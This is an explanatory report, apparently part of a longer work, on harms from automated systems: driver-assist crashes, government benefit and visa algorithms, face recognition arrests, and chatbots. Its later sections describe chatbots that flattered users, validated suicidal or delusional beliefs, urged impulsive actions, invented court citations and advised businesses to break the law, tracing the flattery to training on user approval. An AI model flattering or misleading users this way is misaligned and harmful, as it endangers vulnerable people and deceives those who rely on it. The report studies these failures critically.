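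NHTSA's investigation eventually covered 956 crashes, but investigators set aside more than half, for instance because Autopilot was off or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that allowed them so much freedom, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*. In its closing summary, NHTSA said Autopilot "invited greater driver confidence" because it was easy to switch on and did so much of the driving.

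Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* adds that Tesla receives data on only about 18% of the crashes reported to police, so the true number could be much higher. These counts also don't show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it, because that would require comparable figures for miles driven.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, covering every model with Autopilot. It accepted that the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). A software update added more checks on drivers and suspended automatic steering for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention, Teslarati reported. Four months later NHTSA opened a second inquiry to find out whether the remedy was adequate, listing 20 crashes.

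Tesla could have acted much sooner than its 2023 recall. In 2017, after investigating a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida the year before, the NTSB asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to find better ways of sensing whether a driver was paying attention.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

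Tesla said the verdict was wrong and that it would appeal. It argued that McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, and that no car could have prevented the crash. The jury evidently accepted much of this, since it gave McGee most of the blame. But a driver's carelessness does not excuse a company that could foresee it, and the NTSB had warned about inattentive drivers before Benavides died.

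### Waymo's record

The best evidence that automated driving can prevent harm comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent. Its cars have no driver whose attention could lapse. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026.

Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends on how it estimated the human rate. Police reports miss many minor crashes, and taxis that work mainly on city streets should be compared with people driving on similar streets. In a 2024 study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars. Insurance claims avoid the gaps in police reports, so the study is a useful check, but it was not fully independent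 because Waymo employees co-wrote it.

The evidence is weaker for deaths than for injuries. American drivers are involved in a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so we would expect about three over 270 million miles. With such small numbers, one bad crash would greatly change the comparison.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune. Carscoops reported that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of them for a fault it could not yet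 fix.

The freeway incidents would not change the 82% figure, because it counts only crashes with injuries. A car that enters a construction zone but misses the workers is not counted. The regulator treated the incidents as warnings and acted before anyone was hurt.

### Safer on average, with a fault left in

Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, and an automated fleet has 180, or 82% fewer. In ten of the 180, the car drives on with a person trapped underneath. If engineers fix that fault and prevent those ten crashes, the fleet will have 170, or 83% fewer. The fix spares ten people a terrible injury but changes the overall reduction by only one percentage point.

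The average matters for deciding whether the cars should be on the road at all. If a city banned the fleet because of those ten crashes, and its passengers went back to human drivers, the city could expect 820 more injury crashes over the same distance. But as with the sepsis alert, the company can keep the system running while it fixes the fault. If the fault is confined to certain conditions, as with Waymo's freeway problems, the company can also stop driving in those conditions until it has a fix.

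A good record, like the ten years without a failure in the earlier example, can also be too short to reveal a rare fault. The Cruise crash was the company's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, according to Quinn Emanuel. Engineers could learn almost nothing from those miles about how the car would behave with someone underneath it, because that situation had not come up. They would have had to test for it with a dummy or a simulation.

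Companies have an extra reason to look for such faults in automated cars, because a fault in a fleet's software is in every car that runs it, whereas a distracted driver is a danger in only one car. Sharing software also makes repair easier, since an engineer who finds the fault can correct it in the whole fleet with one update.

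## What harm has followed when governments and police act on automated outputs?

A single fault in government software can affect everyone the system deals with. A benefits office that uses a faulty formula can wrongly accuse thousands of people before anyone corrects the error.

Some of this software is not AI in the usual sense. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, and Michigan's MiDAS applied fixed rules. The Dutch tax authority had a model that learned from past cases, and modern face recognition programs also use machine learning. In a British dispute over English tests, even the expert witnesses did not know which voice recognition software the testing company had used.

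Researchers study these systems together because officials act on their outputs in much the same way. Raji and colleagues cite work showing that many supposedly intelligent systems in public agencies are simple models built from hand-written rules. A person wrongly accused of fraud needs an official who will check the accusation, or an appeal she can use, whether the accusation came from a neural network or a spreadsheet.

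### Michigan's false fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided who qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. It ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and also judged claims dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology. The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in roughly that period. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. That came to at least 20,000 false accusations, according to The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016).

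The 93% error rate applies to only some of the agency's fraud findings. Staff had some part in about 28,000 others, where the error rate was lower but still significant. Human involvement apparently helped, but not enough to make the findings trustworthy.

Claimants who sued the agency alleged that MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud, even when the agency had sent it to an online account the person no longer used. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. Innocent people received fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). One of them, Brian Russell, who had two young children, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state cleared him two years later.

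Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. But many people could not appeal in time because the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014. A missing appeal is itself a failure mode, because it harms the person accused and hides the error from the agency.

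Suppose a system makes 1,000 fraud findings and 900 are false. If all 900 innocent people appeal and win, the agency will soon see that something is badly wrong. If only 50 of them hear of the accusation in time to appeal, and all 50 win, 950 findings will stand. A manager who counts every unchallenged finding as correct will think the system is right 95% of the time, when it is right 10%.

The agency should have taken the successful appeals as a warning while MiDAS was still running. Their high success rate could not show how many of the other findings were wrong, since innocent people are more likely to appeal, but it was a good reason to check a random sample of them. The agency therefore failed to monitor the system as well as lacking a safeguard.

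The agency later moved away from automated findings, and the state reassigned the agency's director, according to Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017). In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement the same year.

### Robodebt's averages

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government looked for overpaid benefits by comparing what people had reported earning each fortnight with their tax records. The tax records covered longer periods, so the scheme divided the income evenly across each period, a method known as income averaging (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026).

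Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. In this invented example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$200. She truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits. Her income for the year is A$26,000 (13 × A$2,000), an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight out of work | What happened | What averaging assumes |
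|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit | A$600 | 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the scheme would calculate a debt of 13 × A$400 = A$5,200, although she owes nothing. Averaging would give the right answer if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. But people often claim benefits because their earnings have changed, so the method was least accurate for many of the people it was used to check.

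The government then asked the person to explain the discrepancy, and if she did not provide enough information, it treated the calculated debt as real. It could deduct the money from later benefits, seize her tax refund or take it from her bank account. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Officials were warned before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers inside the social services department advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might not comply, and a policy adviser added that the calculated debts might be wrong. In February 2015, a briefing to ministers included the department's advice that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing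 income would stay the same. It promised to save A$1.7 billion over five years as part of a wider package. The Federal Court quoted these findings from a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry.

Tribunal members also found the fault and repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government kept using it on other people. An appeal can correct one person's debt and still leave the formula in use, unless someone in the agency has to respond to the tribunal's reasons.

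Robodebt is the clearest case here of officials releasing a system despite a known failure. The Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It is less certain whether particular officials committed misfeasance, a legal wrong. Claimants would have had to prove that the officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was, and the case settled before trial.

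The judge who approved the settlement wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt claim. Relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death can now seek compensation. The government cancelled the debts based on averaging, returned the A$751 million and paid A$112 million under an earlier settlement. The new settlement adds as much as A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. Most people who repaid a false debt can choose a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment, and the last payments may not arrive until July 2028.

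### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch model selected people to investigate, rather than calculating what they supposedly owed, as Robodebt did. It scored applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). It used a few dozen indicators, including second nationality, and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Such a model can reproduce inspectors' past choices about whom to check. If they mostly checked parents with a second nationality, they will have found most of the errors in those parents' applications, and the model may learn to rate such parents as risky.

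Dutch officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). This case has no error rate comparable to Michigan's 93%, because the model only selected applications for checking. Much of the damage came after that selection, because the tax authority interpreted the law so strictly that a small mistake could cost parents a whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until 2019. Even a perfectly fair model would have sent some parents into that process.

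Under the court's position, parents could appeal, but an appeal could not help them. The head of the Dutch data protection authority later described the court's rulings as "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). Some parents were also on a separate blacklist of about 250,000 possible fraudsters. According to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*, an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on the list, and nobody could get off it. The AI Incident Database includes a report that being on the blacklist raised a parent's risk score for childcare benefit.

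The tax authority had good reason to find the problem earlier. It should have deleted its records of second nationality in 2014, but it still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Dutch News (2021) reported that Amnesty's researchers found the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model. The missing assessment and the data protection authority's finding of unlawful discrimination suggest that nobody had properly tested for this failure, although officials deliberately chose nationality as an indicator.

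The childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but this only moved money between public bodies. The government had offered more direct redress in December 2020, when it promised to pay at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim.

The Dutch data protection authority warned that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms in 2023. It wrote that "very little has changed" since parliament investigated the affair, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). NL Times reported that in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

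### English tests and cancelled visas

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, acted on software output that people had checked. In February 2014 the BBC exposed organised cheating in an English test that foreign students took for their visas. Stand-ins sat the speaking test for candidates, and invigilators read out answers to the multiple-choice papers. Courts later convicted 25 people of organising the fraud.

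Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American non-profit that provided the test, then used voice recognition software to look for the same voice under different candidates' names. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) describes the process. The software flagged 88% of about 66,000 tests taken in Britain and abroad. Two trained listeners independently checked each flagged recording and confirmed 58% of the matches, leaving at least some doubt about the rest. Without the listeners, ETS would have accused many more people on weak evidence.

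ETS declared 33,663 (58%) of the 58,458 tests taken in Britain invalid. It marked another 39% as questionable, often because of suspicious patterns at the test centre, and cleared the remaining 2,222. The Home Office cancelled the visas of people with invalid results if it could identify them. People with questionable results kept their visas but had to take another test to extend them.

ETS had never used voice recognition to find cheats in this test. It ran no pilot and had no control group, such as recordings from candidates known to be honest, to show how often the method accused innocent people. The Home Office sent staff to inspect the process in June 2014 but did not make sure any of them had relevant expertise, according to the Committee of Public Accounts' *English language tests for overseas students* (2019). The Home Office did not commission an independent expert until 2016, after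 two years of cancelling visas.

The experts disagreed widely about the error rate:

| Estimate | How often the method was wrong |
|---|---|
| Expert for the National Union of Students, 2015 | Software in up to 20% of cases, listeners in up to 30% |
| Expert for the Home Office, 2016 | Well under 1% after both checks |
| Upper Tribunal's *DK and RK* (2022) | 1%, or possibly 3% |

The first row gives separate rates for the two steps, so it does not mean that 20% or 30% of the final accusations were false. The Home Office's expert started from a 2% error rate in a pilot on a different ETS test, and reasoned that the listeners' strictness would have reduced it. The National Audit Office judged that this expert was better informed than the students' expert, but not enough to settle the question. Neither expert had heard many of the recordings or knew how accurate the listeners were.

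The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, reached the firmest conclusion, calling the voice evidence "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable", partly because eyewitness accounts and criminal trials had confirmed cheating on a large scale. Both students in the case had obtained their recordings, and neither claimed the voice was their own. The tribunal supported the evidence again in 2024. An all-party group of MPs had called the evidence "confused, misleading, incomplete and unsafe" in 2019, according to EIN, an immigration law network. The tribunal could not admit the group's report because of parliamentary privilege, but it considered what three experts had told the MPs and found nothing that substantially undermined the Home Office's case.

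The tribunal's estimate deserves more weight than the MPs' criticism because lawyers on both sides could question the witnesses. The estimate still allows for a lot of harm, since an error rate of 1% among 33,663 invalid results would mean about 340 wrong results, and 3% would mean about 1,000. The 2022 ruling also does not justify what the Home Office did in 2014, when it did not know the error rate. The tribunal described the department's early evidence as "stumbling and insecure".

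People wrongly accused of cheating had trouble proving their innocence. The Home Office told those with invalid results to leave the country immediately, and some could appeal only from abroad. Courts ruled in December 2017 that appeals from abroad did not protect these people's rights. By March 2019, tribunals had heard about 12,500 appeals by people linked to invalid or questionable results, and the Home Office had lost about 40% of them. Many of those who won did so on grounds other than the cheating allegation, such as family life. Of the first 385 appeals the Home Office lost, 17% ended with proof of innocence and 57% with a finding that cheating was not proven.

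At least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left Britain by then, including about 2,500 the government forcibly removed, though some left for unrelated reasons. There is still no general compensation scheme. The government has settled a few claims, according to Eastern Eye's *English test scandal students launch legal action against Home Office*, and a minister said in 2023 that the existing measures were sufficient.

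Automation can also cause problems in language tests when no cheating is involved. In June 2026, the exams regulator Ofqual fined the test provider IELTS £875,000 after problems with an automated system led to nearly 100,000 wrongly marked tests (Times Higher Education, *IELTS fined £875,000 over marking failures*, 2026).

### False matches in a large database

Face recognition can mislead police even when its error rate is very low, because one search compares a suspect's face with millions of others. Suppose police have a picture of a thief and a database with photographs of 10 million people. The software wrongly matches two different people only once in a million comparisons:

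expected false matches = 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the thief is in the database and the software finds him, police will have 11 matches, one of which is right. If he isn't in the database, they will have ten matches, all of them wrong. The police can't tell from the matches alone whether the thief is among them.

Suppose a better program makes only one false match in 100 million comparisons, or an average of 0.1 per search. Police run 1,000 searches, and the thief is in the database in half of them. Even if the program finds all 500 thieves, it will also produce about 100 false matches, so one match in six will point to an innocent person. Many police systems make this worse because every search returns a list of the closest faces, however weak the resemblance.

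A witness is not always an independent check on a facial recognition match. The software picks out people who look like the thief, so a witness who sees one of them in a photo line-up may also misidentify that person.

### Robert Williams and later arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. They suspected him of stealing watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in 2018. Michigan's state police had run a blurry image from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which suggested Williams's old driving licence photograph as a match.

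Detectives then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who chose Williams. She had not seen the theft and had only watched the same video, so her choice added almost no new evidence. Prosecutors later dropped the case. Detroit's police chief said that year that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it alone. His estimate was rough, but it shows that the department understood how unreliable a match alone could be.

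In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its rules on face recognition. Its police may no longer arrest someone or hold a photo line-up solely because of a match. The city also agreed to review earlier cases in which police had used the technology to get an arrest warrant.

By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches, and most of the people arrested were Black. It found that police could have ruled out most of these people with basic checks, such as confirming alibis, comparing tattoos or following up on fingerprints and DNA. The newspaper also examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence.

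The count has grown since. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert, on an accusation of exposing himself to a woman. Face recognition software had suggested him, and the woman then picked him out of a photo line-up. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone's location data indicated he had been miles away. Police often do not tell defendants that they used face recognition, so other cases have probably gone uncounted.

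These arrests are few compared with the number of searches, and police also arrest innocent people because of mistaken witnesses. Face recognition can also help clear innocent people and identify guilty ones. In 2022 a lawyer in Florida used it to find a witness who confirmed that his client, Andrew Conlyn, had been the passenger, not the driver, in a fatal crash. Prosecutors dropped the charge. In 2018 police in Maryland used it to identify a man who had killed five people at a newspaper office and refused to give his name.

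The software has also improved greatly. In 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested programs on a database of 26.6 million photographs. The best failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% four years earlier, and leading programs have improved since. But these searches mostly used clear portraits of people who were in the database, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often police will get a false match from a blurry image of someone who isn't. In 2019 NIST also found that many programs, when comparing pairs of photographs, made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black faces as for white ones, though some of the best showed much smaller differences.

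A smaller database makes false matches rarer. London's Metropolitan Police scans passers-by and compares them with a watchlist of thousands of wanted people, rather than millions of drivers. It reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. An officer is also there to check an alert before making an arrest. Detroit's detectives did not have Williams in front of them when they received the match, but they had about ten months before his arrest to find out where he was on the day of the theft.

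## What harm has followed from chatbots?

Police officers can check a face recognition match before they arrest anyone, but when someone asks a chatbot for advice at home, there is usually no professional to check the answer. This makes it especially dangerous when a chatbot agrees with a user who is wrong or states a falsehood with confidence.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. It can arise late in training, when developers use reinforcement learning to adjust a model that can already write. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model produces responses to a prompt, engineers rate them with reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the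 weight given to each strongly affects how the model behaves.

Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a shop that sells only left-handed scissors. A candid answer warns him that he will have few customers, and a flattering one praises his courage. The scores here are invented.

| Answer | Usefulness | User approval | Reward if approval counts for 20% | Reward if approval counts for 50% |
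|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the candid answer when approval counts for less than 37.5% and the flattering one when it counts for more. Engineers could raise the weight several times without changing which answer wins, then make the flattering answer win with one more small increase.

A user's approval is a proxy for whether an answer helped. Someone who clicks "thumbs up" within seconds of reading an answer may not lose his savings by acting on it until the following year. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the GPT-4o update that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, a post on its user forum).

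### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

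The new version did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, which cover mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The company also gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. None of the release tests measured sycophancy.

Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI had to choose between good test results and vague doubts. It released the update because users in a trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which training had just begun to reward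 more heavily.

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong, and that night they changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI admitted that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It did not report any injuries, so the episode is good evidence of a failure but weak evidence of harm. It fits best under failures that nobody tested for, although a test was available, as Ren and colleagues had used a sycophancy benchmark in 2024. In OpenAI's favour, the company was monitoring the update and withdrew it within days, and it disclosed most of what outsiders know about the mistake.

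OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testers, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce small updates and their known limitations. It conceded that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

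### Lawsuits over suicides and delusions

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents filed what their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says was the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o made their son psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Fortune (2025) reported that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. Raine died two weeks before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so that update cannot have contributed to his death.

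OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, it said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The referrals are relevant, but they do not show what the chatbot's other messages contained. A history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to prove that the chatbot caused his death, but people with such a history are also the ones who most need its safeguards to work.

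On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how users reach emergency services (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). OpenAI conceded in the post that the safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. This matters because Raine and several other people in these cases talked to ChatGPT for months, though it does not establish that the safeguards failed in any one of their conversations.

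Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The claim that the release came too early has some support outside the lawsuits. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

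But those tests were meant to find dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and several more weeks of them might have revealed nothing about emotional dependence. OpenAI has said it still had no release test for sycophancy a year later. The lack of this test is therefore better documented than the alleged warnings, and may have mattered more than the short schedule.

Other suits concern delusions. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was a threat to him. Fortune (2025) described the case as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide, and the first wrongful-death suit over a chatbot to name Microsoft as a defendant. Soelberg's estate is suing separately in federal court, where a judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the case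 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling concerned the overlap with the state case, not whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

The person who carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 had earlier had conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police about them, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly apologised, according to Edelson PC. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty people who were present at the shooting filed complaints in September, accusing executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety. OpenAI's admission does not establish whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting.

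Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters, faced similar claims earlier. One involved a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot. Jiao and colleagues note that the chatbot did not direct him to crisis help. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over injuries to young users, including the suicides of two teenagers (Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). A settlement ends a dispute without a finding of fault.

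Most of the claims against OpenAI remain open. In February 2026 a judge grouped 12 state cases in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In October the law firm Tech Justice Law filed three more cases that it expected to join them, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. No judge or jury is known to have decided whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

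### How common such conversations are

Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots harm people, because families sue after a tragedy and nobody sues over a conversation that helped. OpenAI published a broader estimate in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. It found explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of 0.15% of users each week, and possible signs of psychosis or mania in those of 0.07%:

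possible suicidal planning or intent: 0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week

possible psychosis or mania: 0.07% × 800 million = 560,000 people a week

These are counts of people who may have been in distress, not of people whom ChatGPT harmed. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service with this many users will receive many messages about it. But even a rare failure in these conversations could affect a lot of people. If ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people in a week.

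Trials give some evidence of both benefit and harm. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. By the end, those who chose to use it more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so some people may have used it more because they were already lonely. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

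In a 2025 trial, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with mental health problems to either a waiting list or immediate access to Therabot, a chatbot the team had built for therapy. Among depressed people who used it, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% over four weeks, much more than in the waiting group. But clinicians had helped to write Therabot's training material, and staff watched its conversations and could step in. The trial is evidence that a chatbot can help people in distress, but it did not test a general-purpose chatbot used without supervision.

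Chatbots probably help some distressed people and harm others. The benefit is better measured, but only for a supervised product. The evidence of the gravest harm is mainly individual histories that courts have not yet examined. A developer doesn't need to know whether the help outweighs the harm to look for conversations that go badly, and OpenAI's estimate shows that the company can find many of the users at risk.

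### Invented court citations

A language model writes by predicting plausible text. Court citations have a regular form of two names, a volume, a page and a year, so a model can produce a convincing citation to a case that never existed. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that common tests encourage such inventions. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that always guesses will outscore one that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

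Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of legal decisions in which someone relied on material that AI had invented. According to Vaquill, a legal technology vendor, it listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 in late December 2025, so the database grew by about five cases a day between the two dates.

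Like the incident records discussed earlier, the database has no denominator from which to calculate a rate. Part of its growth may come from judges looking harder for false citations. Charlotin includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, while the database omits every false citation that no judge noticed or wrote about. Invented cases are the most common type of error, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations are also frequent, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026).

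Many of those responsible are people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case. Judges usually treat lawyers more severely:

- A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).
- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. He was fined and referred to the state bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.
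- New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented in an appeal against a murder conviction (The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

When lawyers cite cases that a chatbot invented, they also harm other people. Opponents have to pay someone to search for the cases, and judges lose time they could have spent on the dispute. A client can also lose a good case because of a bad lawyer, though Charlotin told Citizen Digital in *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

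Courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for it. That is reasonable, since a lawyer can look up a case in minutes and has had ample warning since the first prominent American example in 2023. Lawyers had further warning in 2024, when Magesh and colleagues tested specialised legal research tools, which look up real documents before answering. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of responses, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes, though figures from 2024 don't measure today's tools.

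But developers share the responsibility, because they know of the failure and sell the product to people who are likely to trust it. Warnings and training have not been enough. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not exist. His firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned of the mistake, he deleted only the quotation marks, so the filing still misdescribed the cases. The court fined him $2,500.

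Better models will not necessarily solve this. Even the best models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 2% to 4% of easy questions wrong on a single try. That is not a rate of invented citations, but an error rate that low can still add up. Suppose a chatbot invents one citation in 50, independently each time, and a lawyer asks it for 20:

chance of at least one invented citation = 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

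Two out of three such briefs would contain no invented citations. A lawyer who checks the first few briefs and finds nothing wrong may well stop checking, which is the same automation bias that affected the doctors and drivers.

### New York City's business chatbot

In autumn 2023 New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's AI service, to help business owners understand local rules. The following March, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found that it was advising them to break the law. It said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. Rejecting those tenants had been illegal, with some exceptions, since 2008, according to Quartz.

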